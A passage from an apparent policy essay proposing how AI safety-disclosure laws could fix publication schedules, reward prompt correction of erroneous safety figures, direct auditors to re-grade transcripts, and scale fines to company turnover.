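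AI companies that list on the stock market may still not publish safety metrics regularly. The owners of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory have been listed for many years, and neither publishes anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports.

### What a law should fix and what it should leave open

A statute can set a publication date and require companies to state their configurations and sample sizes without specifying which tests to use, because those rules still apply when a test goes out of date. California law already includes a three-month interval. The legislature could require companies to publish the summaries they send to the state, with dangerous details removed.

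A correction rule could be almost as simple. A developer that made an honest mistake is now protected because it acted in good faith. The legislature could limit that protection to developers that publish a correction within 30 days of learning that a material figure was wrong. A company that finds and admits its errors would then be safer in court than one that stays silent, which answers part of the worry about candour. The rule would not help with a company that avoids looking for errors. To find those errors, the annual auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 would need instructions to re-grade a sample of the previous year's transcripts.

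The penalty would need to rise as well. A $1 million fine is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model by a day, so a company weighing the two would choose the fine. Fines based on a percentage of turnover, as in Europe, would be better, provided the largest go to companies that conceal errors rather than report them.
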